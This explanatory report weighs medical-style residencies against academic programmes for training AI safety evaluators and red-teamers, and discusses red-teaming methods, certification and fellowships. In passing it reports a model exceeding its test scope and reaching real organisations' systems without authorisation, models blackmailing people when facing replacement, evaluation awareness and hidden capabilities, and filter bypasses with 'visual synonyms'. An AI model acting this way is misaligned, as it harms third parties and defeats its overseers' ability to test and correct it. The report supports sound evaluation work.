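# Would a medical-style residency train AI safety evaluators and red-teamers better than academic programmes?

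## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

AI safety evaluators test AI systems for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. Some work for the companies that build the systems, some for outside organisations and some for governments. One proposal for training more of them is modelled on the medical residency. Trainees would work on AI systems that people use, under experienced evaluators, and would gain responsibility as they proved themselves. The more familiar alternative is a university programme.

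A foundation, ministry or research institute that wants competent evaluators can fund either a master's programme or supervised placements. A master's programme requires lecturers, coursework and a thesis. Placements require stipends, supervisors' time and some way for trainees to work with real systems. Few funders could do both at scale, and the need is fairly pressing. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) that outside testing firms were short of skills and had trouble finding talent. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff and contractors of the companies being tested.

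Kalkar and colleagues list two new state laws that add deadlines. An Illinois statute of July 2026 requires the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, and a Californian statute requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A two-year master's programme that opened in autumn 2027 would produce its first graduates in 2029, after the Illinois audits begin. A three-year residency would finish later still, but its trainees would do supervised work from the first year.

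### Evaluation, red-teaming and assurance

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Before releasing GPT-5, for example, OpenAI arranged for outside organisations to test its ability in laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. Other evaluations concern a model's tendencies. According to its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception and sabotage in July 2026, and compared it with recent models and pre-release versions.

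*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. It reserves "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used for training. It defines an "audit" as a systematic examination by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. Anyone designing a curriculum should distinguish these activities, because two years of testing models does not teach a trainee to read a company's governance records or interview its staff, and the audits the paper proposes would require both.

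Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which the tester plays the opponent and looks for harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The practice was used in Cold War simulations and then computer security before it reached AI. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes answered in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. It also reports that others could bypass the filters on the image generator DALL-E with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and that OpenAI strengthened the filters before deployment.

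People disagree about how much the term "red-teaming" should cover. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a whole plan, and that in AI it has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. If they are right, a placement spent writing attack prompts teaches only a small part of the job. In this report, "evaluator" includes red-teamers except where the difference matters.

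AI assurance is the broadest of these terms. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, follow the UK government in defining it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. It includes evaluation, red-teaming, auditing and impact assessments, in which an assessor works out before deployment how a system will affect people. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who broadly agreed on the purpose of assurance but named such different methods that no coherent set of activities emerged. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that assurance may not yet have a settled job description to train people for.

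### Who is testing whom

Evaluators also differ in their relation to the developer, the company that builds the system under test. Groves and colleagues set out the usual scheme:

- First-party testing is a company's assessment of its own products. A developer's internal red team attacking a model before launch is doing first-party work.
- Second-party testing is work by an outside organisation under contract to the company. Apollo Research's current project inside OpenAI fits this description.
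- Third-party testing, in the strict sense, is work by reviewers who have no contract with the company at all. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's Office of the Auditor General requested data on an algorithmic system at the state's unemployment agency. The agency depended on an outside supplier for the data and did not provide it completely or on time.

Groves and colleagues concede that the line between second and third party blurs in practice, and much of the writing on AI ignores it. The more common, looser usage calls any organisation outside the developer a third-party evaluator if it tests the developer's systems or checks its safety claims. This looser sense suits the question of a residency better. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers typically share non-public information with outsiders through individually negotiated contracts, so a strict definition would exclude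 most of the places where a trainee could see a system from the inside. However, "third-party" in the looser sense doesn't guarantee independence, so a reader has to check who is paying the evaluator.

### What a medical residency is

After medical school, a new doctor begins a residency, a paid hospital post that lasts roughly three to seven years in the United States, depending on the specialty. Residents treat patients under the supervision of senior physicians, known in North America as attendings, and do much of the work. Grover's *I became a good doctor by doing it badly first*, a physician's account of training in Canada, describes trainees taking histories, writing notes and placing orders while the attending oversees them, catches errors and makes the high-stakes judgments. Supervisors step back as the resident shows competence, which is called graded responsibility. Many programmes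 organise this around entrustable professional activities, which are defined pieces of work that a trainee may do with less supervision once a supervisor judges them ready. At the end, the doctor can seek board certification, a specialty body's recognition of fitness to practise in that field. A specialist writing in Healthy Debate's *Canada promised to watch its doctors train. We never did* (2026) complains that Canada's 2017 reform required supervisors to watch trainees perform each task, but that they largely don't. This is one doctor's opinion, but it is a concern for anyone planning to copy the model.

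A medical residency follows academic training and does not replace it. Every resident has already been through medical school, so medicine offers no evidence about what happens when people skip the degree and go straight to supervised practice. The example of doctors therefore doesn't support funding placements instead of a university programme.

The fairer comparison may therefore be between a degree plus a residency and a degree alone. But any advantage for the first group could come from its several extra years of training. A stricter test would compare a degree plus a residency with a degree plus an equal period of further study. In practice, the relevant comparison will often depend on what the funder's budget pays for. A residency adds to a degree if the applicants already hold one in computer science, law or security. If they are school-leavers or career changers without a technical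 background, it is a substitute for a degree, and the medical precedent provides very little evidence about them.

AI evaluation also has no counterpart to medical school. Kalkar and colleagues include evaluation curricula in what the field still lacks. A hospital can assume that a first-year resident knows anatomy and pharmacology, but the host of an AI residency could not assume any common body of knowledge and would have to test for it on entry or teach it. The closest thing to a residency now is the fellowship, a mentored placement in AI safety research that usually sits outside any degree and lasts a few months, a fraction of the time a hospital has to observe a resident.

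### Certifying people, accrediting organisations

People also often confuse certification with accreditation. Certification of a person recognises that they have shown a stated competence. Accreditation is recognition by an authorised body that an organisation is fit to train, test or certify. In medicine, a specialty board certifies the doctor, and a different body accredits the residency programme. In AI, UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. This accreditation would not guarantee that every red-teamer employed by such a firm is competent.

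A residency would need both certification and accreditation. Certification would give graduates something to show an employer besides the name of their host, and accreditation would keep companies from simply relabelling their junior posts as residencies. The British government has considered both and, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, decided to start with individuals and leave the accreditation of firms for later.

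### Three questions inside the claim

The claim that a residency would train evaluators better than a university can now be split into three questions:

1. Does supervised practice teach this work better than academic study does?
2. Can real deployments supply the practice?
3. Can anyone vouch for the result?

The answers to these questions can differ. Supervised practice might teach very well and still be of little use if developers will not admit trainees. Even if the places exist and the teaching works, an employer or regulator might be unable to tell a good graduate from a weak one. Each question also depends on a different kind of evidence, so confidence in one answer should not carry over to the others.

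The evidence on teaching is indirect. No published trial appears to compare evaluators trained through supervised practice with those trained through a degree. The case for a residency rests on medicine, other professions that have tried residencies, and the early record of AI fellowships. Authors who write about training AI auditors mostly offer recommendations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls for regularly updated training that fits each person's role, and suggests that it may include practical exercises and simulated failures. This advice is sensible, but nobody has tested it against a lecture course. The analogy with medicine is also weak because evaluators may get less feedback than residents do. A resident who makes a wrong diagnosis often finds out because the patient fails to recover, but an evaluator who misses a flaw may never hear about it.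 Without feedback, practice can increase an evaluator's confidence faster than their skill.

There is very little direct evidence on the question about deployments, and all of it is recent. Brundage and colleagues define deploying a system as making it available for direct, economically relevant use, whether by the company's own staff or by outsiders. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, as Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). That began to change in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees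 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, six people from Apollo Research began a four-month pilot inside OpenAI, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. Apollo was one of four groups with which OpenAI had signed agreements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups but objected that the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

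These arrangements are evidence that developers will let experienced outsiders in, but much weaker evidence that they will admit trainees. Anthropic lists expertise in assessing frontier models among the things an evaluator needs, and trainees would generally lack it. Trainees could instead be placed at organisations that use AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91 percent of North American respondents said that their organisations used AI in at least one business function. At a bank or hospital that runs someone else's model, a trainee could study how the system behaves with actual staff and customers. The host would rarely have the developer's information about how the model was built, so the trainee would learn a different part of the work.

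There is no authority that employers and regulators would accept as the judge of a graduate's ability. The evidence on this comes from laws, standards and surveys of documents, and most of it shows what does not yet exist. Groves and colleagues named several bodies, among them BABL AI and ForHumanity, that train and certify AI auditors under their own schemes. But one of their interviewees said that some certificates imply real ability while others merely look nice, and that it is hard to know which. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations with a stake in independent evaluation, later wrote in November 2026 that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify or accredit AI evaluators exist. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the schemes Groves and colleagues described already existed.

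*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing whole AI systems, provides similar evidence. More than half of the documents it covers specify no explicit role for the auditor, and fewer than 5 percent refer to an established standard or certification. Over 66 percent of the audits in the review are concepts or proposals, so these figures reflect what researchers write more than what working auditors do. The law is only slightly more developed. The Illinois statute requires "competent" auditors but, according to Kalkar and colleagues, names no body to decide who qualifies. In June 2026, British bodies began work on a skills and competencies framework, which techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes as groundwork for a future certification scheme.

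Observed performance could fill part of the gap before any such scheme opens. Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use, with some test cases hidden in routine work so that evaluators do not know when they are being tested. A planted-flaw test would apply the same idea to trainees. Examiners would build a known fault into a system and see whether the candidate finds it. A pass would be evidence that the candidate can find the kinds of faults the examiners thought to plant, but weaker evidence that the candidate can find faults nobody has yet imagined, which are a large part of what evaluators are there to find.

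## What a competent evaluator or red-teamer must be able to do

To judge a training route, a funder needs to know what trainees will have to do afterwards. In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model within weeks and gives outside evaluators access to find out whether it would help someone break into the computer networks that run a power grid. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described most of the steps in such an evaluation in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates February 2025. Several evaluations published in 2026 provide real examples of what can go wrong.

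### One evaluation, from threat to review

Evaluators begin by writing down who might do the harm, what that person lacks today and how the model could supply it. UK AISI calls this risk modelling. For the power grid, they might decide that expert hackers gain little and that the worrying case is a criminal with modest skills. This takes knowledge of how real attacks happen. The common error is to leave out a route to harm. The team will struggle to notice the gap because it tests only the routes it thought of, so an outsider often has to point it out. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and objected that the argument missed the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research before it could fully automate it.

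Next, an evaluator must turn the threat into a question that a test can answer. A better question than "Is the model dangerous?" is whether people with a year's programming experience can take over a simulated control network within a day, and whether they succeed more often with the model than with a search engine. This requires skill in experimental design, particularly in choosing a safe stand-in for a harm that nobody can ethically produce. An exam about networks, for example, is a bad stand-in if the model scores well but its advice is of little use to people trying to take over a network. UK AISI also wants evaluators to define in advance which results would cross a danger threshold. Otherwise, people may accept the same results but disagree about what they mean. Even with a threshold, companies and reviewers can differ. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's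 Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The evaluators then build the tasks. A common format in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, where the model must find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. Building tasks requires software engineers, people who know the field and a baseline of how well humans or other models do on the same tasks. The usual mistake is to misjudge the difficulty. If the tasks are too hard, every model scores near zero and nobody can tell how close the models are to dangerous capabilities, so UK AISI suggests giving partial credit for intermediate steps. If they are too easy, the scores bunch at the top. METR (2026) had a version of this problem in June 2026, when it tested Anthropic's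 Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

A first score may understate what a model can do, so evaluators must be able to draw out its full capabilities, which is called elicitation. They reword prompts, change settings, train the model further on similar tasks and add software that lets it use tools, known as scaffolding. They also ask the developer for a version without safeguards, since a refusal can otherwise look like an inability. This is mostly machine learning engineering, and the typical error is to stop too early. Evaluators can look for this error in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each run, where a model may have failed only because it ran out of time or mishandled a tool. They can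 also overstate a model's capabilities by tuning their methods on the same tasks they use for the reported score. The score then drops on tasks they had kept aside, which is why UK AISI separates the two sets. A harder problem is that a model might hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than the company believes.

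Running the test requires systems and security engineering, and mistakes at this stage can hurt outsiders. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a UK AISI cyber test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. In four other incidents, the connection was accidental. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an outside partner built the evaluations, and the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet, where they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

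An error like this leaves unexpected public web addresses in the logs, but someone has to check the right logs to find them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. It noticed that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident in it. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

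A script can easily grade a task by checking for the flag, but a written plan or explanation is much harder to grade. For these, experts write a rubric listing what a good answer must contain, and a second AI model often applies it. UK AISI calibrates these automatic graders against scores from human experts. If a grader rewards answers merely for being long or confident, its disagreements with the experts will show a pattern. Missing data can also cause errors. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. METR also criticised the survey's sample size, and one answer has more effect on the result when the sample is small.

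A score from a few dozen runs is only an estimate, so evaluators need statistics to say how far off it could be. For a rate p observed over n independent runs, a rough 95 percent interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). UK AISI's 9 runs out of 43 give a rate of 21 percent, with an interval of about 9 to 33 percent. If the model had behaved well in all 43 runs, the true rate could still have been as high as 7 percent, because the upper limit after zero events is roughly 3/n. Neither figure would apply to cybersecurity tasks in general. People often treat many runs of one task as if they were many tasks, which makes the interval too narrow. The mistake becomes clear when the team adds new tasks and the score falls far outside the reported range.

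Competent evaluators look for reasons a result might be invalid before they believe it. A bug may make a task impossible, the answer may have appeared in the model's training data, or the model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with the question of whether test results carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with adversarial auditing. The skill of spotting invalid results is harder to define than statistics. Evaluators read many transcripts and notice what looks odd, such as a success with no visible work leading to it or a string of failures that all stop at the same line. Teams tend to look for faults only when a result is unwelcome. A reviewer can check for this by asking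 how many transcripts the team read from runs with unsurprising results.

An evaluator's written conclusion should claim as much as the evidence supports and no more. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks. This wording allows that the model might automate part of such a project, or occasionally all of it. METR also disclosed that it had relied partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. A careless writer might report that a model cannot do something when it only did not do it in the tests. A reader can spot this mistake by asking whether a more capable model could have produced the same results. Here, one could have, because METR's tasks had not reached the model's limits.

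Finally, the evaluators defend their report to reviewers, often from the company that gave them access. METR (2026) based its September 2026 assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1 on scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a few of its own tests, for which it had ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Two months later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

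Evaluators in this position must accept edits that protect trade secrets and refuse edits that soften the finding. A series of small edits can weaken a finding without any single edit revealing it, but comparing the first draft with the published text would show the change. METR allowed that comparison in May by releasing both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. The exchange can also improve the work. During METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers asked for more evidence, and both organisations revised their documents several times.

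### Judging when the evidence is enough

Even if every step goes well, someone still has to decide whether the results justify a claim about safety. METR published such a judgement in October 2026, on the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report about misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The section's argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist undetected. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic rated the risk as "low", up from "very low".

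Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that case for METR. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of the text, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

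Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

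A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have approved the report. Jurkovic and colleagues asked what the conclusion rested on, which gave Anthropic and its regulators a reason to reassess the risk soon. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough, the conclusion may not hold for the next, more capable model. METR's May review of the automation risk follows similar reasoning. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own later tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

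It is hard to tell whether these judgements were good. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence, since a moderately risky model would usually not cause one either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. This is also a problem for a residency, because a trainee who watches an experienced reviewer weigh evidence may learn to do it well or may absorb that reviewer's mistakes. Supervisors could reduce this risk by asking trainees to write down their judgement and reasons before they hear anyone else's.

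### A red-teaming exercise, from scope to retest

Red-teaming follows a looser sequence. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI assistant gives unsafe advice. The red team first agrees with the hospital on which version of the system to attack, which harms to look for, what the testers must not touch and how long they have. Setting this scope takes negotiation and some knowledge of the hospital's work. If the scope is too narrow, the findings will all look alike. Forgetting to set a limit is worse, because the team may discover the omission only after a tester has opened a real patient's record.

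The testers then probe the system, which UK AISI does in two ways. In scenario-based probing, experts check whether the model helps with specified steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start from a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how much the model helps them achieve it. Both require persistence and imagination. A tester who finds one weakness may be tempted to keep producing variations of it, which fills the record with near-duplicates.

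For every finding, the tester should save the exact input and output, the model version and the settings, so that a colleague can reproduce it. The colleague should try more than once, because models can answer the same question differently each time. If nobody else can reproduce the finding, either the record is incomplete or the failure is rare. UK AISI notes that red-teamers usually test each scenario only once, and a failure that occurs on every attempt is a different problem from one that occurs once in fifty attempts.

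Rating severity means weighing how bad the harm would be, how likely a user is to encounter it and how much the model adds to what that user could find elsewhere. Beginners may rate an offensive answer as more severe than a dull one that gives the wrong dose of a drug. Having two people rate the same findings separately usually exposes such errors, because their ratings differ. Once the developer has made a fix, the red team retests with the original input, reworded versions and harmless requests on the same subject. Testers often retry only the original input, so they miss cases where the fix blocks that wording but not others. The harmless requests show whether the fix has made the model refuse questions it should answer.

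### How instructions change what red-teamers find

Someone has to write the red-teamers' instructions before the probing starts, and the wording affects what the exercise finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 examples of red-teaming, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified thirteen ways in which the instructions varied. They ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

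Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment with AI models as the attackers. An AI model adapted five real sets of instructions, written for human red-teamers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI. It adapted each set to three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For physical harm, the least detailed versions named only physical harm, the next level named loss of life, and the most detailed named instructions for making a particular poison. The same AI model wrote and refined 100 attack prompts for each version, and they tried every prompt on five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model scored each response out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

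| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the kind of harm. They lowered the success rate from 19.2 to 15.3 percent for autonomy harm and from 14.6 to 12.5 percent for physical harm, but for psychological harm the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7 percent. Feffer and colleagues also found that switching to another kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and switching to another target model by about 1.31. The main patterns held when they repeated the experiment with a frontier model as attacker and as target.

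Together, the four features in the table explained only about 6 percent of the variation in outcomes. The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the result for detail, because the experimenters did not vary those features themselves. They compared five original sets of instructions, which either had the features or lacked them but also differed in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants. A person might ignore bad instructions or follow them more rigidly than an AI model would.

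Still, the experiment gives a good reason to treat instruction-writing as part of the job. If a red team reports few harms, its instructions may be partly responsible. Trainees who only follow someone else's instructions will not learn to spot this. To practise, trainees could write two versions of the same brief, run both against one model and compare the findings. With an openly available model, this needs no confidential access, so a university could set the exercise as easily as a developer. Instruction-writing may also become a larger part of the work as AI systems take over more of the attacking and grading.

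### What subject experts contribute

Some failures are visible only to people who know the subject. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) describes an exercise in which 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals tested versions of ChatGPT on real clinical cases. They looked for problems with safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. Six medically trained reviewers then reviewed the prompts and responses again.

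The exercise covered 376 prompts and 1,504 responses, of which 20.1 percent were inappropriate. The rate was 25.8 percent for GPT-3.5, 16 percent for GPT-4 and 17.8 percent for GPT-4 with internet access. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the event, scored 20.4 percent on the same benchmark, worse than GPT-4. Of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately, 21.5 percent got inappropriate responses from updated models. A red team that retests only the earlier failures would miss these new failures.

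All of these models are now old, so their error rates are little guide to those of current ones. The rates also measure the models, not the testers, so they can't show how many failures the clinicians caught that the engineers would have missed. To find that out, researchers would have to give both groups the same responses and count the failures each missed. The gap would plausibly be large for something like a subtle drug interaction and small for a leaked patient name.

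A residency of a year or two is too short to turn a programmer into a physician, so it could either admit clinicians, biologists or security specialists and teach them testing, or teach technical trainees to work with such experts. The technical trainees would have to learn to ask experts useful questions and to recognise when a problem is beyond their own knowledge.

### Which skills a course can teach

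With no trial to go by, any sorting of these skills is a judgement based on the nature of the tasks, and practitioners disagree about which competencies matter most. A course seems suitable where a teacher can set a problem, knows the answer and can mark the result. By that standard, universities can teach a large part of the job:

- Statistics, including intervals for small samples and the treatment of repeated runs.
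- Experimental design, including baselines, thresholds set in advance and tasks held back for the final test.
- Machine learning and software engineering, including elicitation, scaffolding, secure test environments and logging.

Threat modelling, instruction-writing and severity rating are learned partly in the classroom and partly on the job. A lecturer can explain the principles and set realistic cases, but trainees will probably need experts to criticise many of their attempts before their work becomes reliable.

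Other skills seem to depend more heavily on practice. Noticing a broken test requires a sense of what normal runs look like, which people get by reading many of them. Courses and exams can use transcripts with planted flaws, but students who know they are looking for a fault have an easier task than an evaluator with a deadline and no particular reason to suspect one. Students can also rehearse negotiating scope in a seminar, but the classmate playing the developer has no launch date or trade secrets to protect.

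The case for learning through practice is probably strongest for the skill of judging when evidence is sufficient, because evaluators must weigh test results, a company's private information and their doubts about both. Trainees also get the least feedback on this skill. A supervisor can catch a misread transcript the same afternoon, but may share a trainee's misplaced trust in a risk report.

This division is a reason to teach the technical foundations before a placement begins. One lecturer can teach confidence intervals to a hundred students at once, whereas a trainee who arrives without understanding them will take up the time of one of the few experienced evaluators.

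## How evaluators and red-teamers are trained now

People train for evaluation work through university degrees, short mentored fellowships and jobs at the organisations that do the testing, and many combine these. ARENA, a London bootcamp that teaches the machine learning skills needed for AI safety work, reports that 12 of the 26 people who finished its course in June 2026 held or were pursuing doctorates. A funder therefore has to ask what each kind of training adds for people who may already have had another.

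### Degrees and the first course in AI evaluation

A doctorate takes longest, usually three or four years in Britain and often five or more in the United States. Examiners judge whether the thesis is sound and makes an original contribution. Britain's centres for doctoral training admit students in yearly groups and add shared teaching to each student's own research. One centre specialises in safe and trusted AI.

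Other bodies support doctorates in neighbouring subjects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for a cohort of 14. One fellow will build a test environment for groups of AI agents, including decoy agents that probe for collusion. LASR, a British AI security research laboratory, works with universities on doctorates in that field. Any of these doctorates could produce an excellent evaluator, but a thesis examiner does not have to check whether the candidate can plan a test in two weeks or defend a finding to a developer.

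A master's degree takes one or two years and is assessed through coursework, exams and usually a dissertation. It is well suited to teaching the technical foundations of evaluation. A student would normally take one in AI, computer science, statistics or security, and specialise in evaluation through the dissertation.

The International Programme on AI Evaluation is meant to be more specific. Its organisers describe it in *AI Evaluation Programme* as a foundation for the first master's degree in the field. The first round began online in February 2026 and ended with a week in Valencia in May. It took about 150 hours, less than four full working weeks. Participants did a small project for each module. For the capstone, small teams designed and carried out an original evaluation study under a mentor.

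*Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026) is an account of the programme by a doctoral student at the safe and trusted AI centre. The programme chose 40 fellows from more than 600 applicants and drew on statistics, human-computer interaction and psychometrics, the measurement of abilities and traits through tests. Speakers came from UK AISI, Apollo Research and several developers, and the week in Valencia included red-teaming exercises. For the capstone, Mason-Williams presented a study with Microsoft Research on how differences in models' behavioural tendencies affect their performance on reasoning tasks.

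Mason-Williams came away asking more often whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure. That habit is valuable for an evaluator, and notably, someone already doing a doctorate on AI systems found it new. But this is one participant's account, on their own doctoral centre's website, and it doesn't show how well the 40 fellows can now evaluate a model.

### Fellowships and bootcamps

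Most fellowships are much shorter than degrees and centre on one research project. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) run fellowships for outside researchers. LASR Labs, a London programme separate from the security laboratory LASR, puts participants in small teams. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. ARENA teaches a set curriculum through exercises, so it is closer to an intensive course.

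| Programme | Length | Supervision | What participants produce | Outcomes the programme reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, often with an extension | A mentor and a research manager | A research plan and a presented project | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field; more than 215 publications |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Anthropic researchers, who propose the projects | A public output such as a paper | Over 65% published; over 35% joined Anthropic |
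| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | About 5 months, to February 2027 | OpenAI mentors | A paper, benchmark or dataset | None yet, as the first cohort is still at work |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | One supervisor for each team of 3 or 4 | One paper per team | 90% of alumni went on to AI safety or security |
| Astra (Constellation) | 5 months | A mentor, with research managers | A safety research project | Over 80% of the first cohort in full-time safety roles |
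| ARENA | 5 weeks | Teaching assistants | Exercises and a capstone project | 6 of 26 had job offers, all from before the course |

The table understates how long many MATS fellows stay. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists the winter 2027 programme as 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, or 480 hours, about three times as long as the International Programme. For the autumn 2026 cohort, which had a ten-week main phase, MATS said over 80 percent of fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months. A fellow with an extension would spend roughly 8 to 14 months in the programme, long enough for a supervisor to see how they handle several pieces of work.

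The supervision, however, resembles thesis supervision. According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, research managers meet most fellows and mentors weekly to discuss strategy and clear obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium. These milestones help show whether a project is going well, but they don't require anyone to watch the fellow run an evaluation, or to decide which tasks the fellow may now do alone.

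Fellowships at AI developers offer less contact with live systems than their names might suggest. Anthropic's fellows mainly use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public interfaces, according to the University of Chicago's notice for students, *Anthropic Fellows Program*. OpenAI gives its fellows credits for its public interface but no access to internal systems. They also usually have no authority over product releases, according to Waters (2026) in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*. Their work is generally advisory, and OpenAI has not explained how it would use their findings in product decisions.

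Fellows' work can still reach a deployed system. Anthropic reports that one fellow developed a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) using only a handful of examples. The method became a key part of the safeguards on some of Anthropic's models. Other fellows tested 16 models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. This is serious red-teaming, but in medical terms these fellows are closer to laboratory researchers whose treatments reach patients than to residents on a ward.

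LASR Labs teaches participants to judge which research questions deserve the effort, because this skill often takes years to learn. The other programmes tend to leave it to mentors. In the first week, participants learn about and criticise several possible projects before they join a team. The teams then have 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. Current and past supervisors include staff of UK AISI and Apollo Research, so some participants learn from working evaluators. However, three or four people work on each paper, so an outsider can't easily tell from it what any one of them can do.

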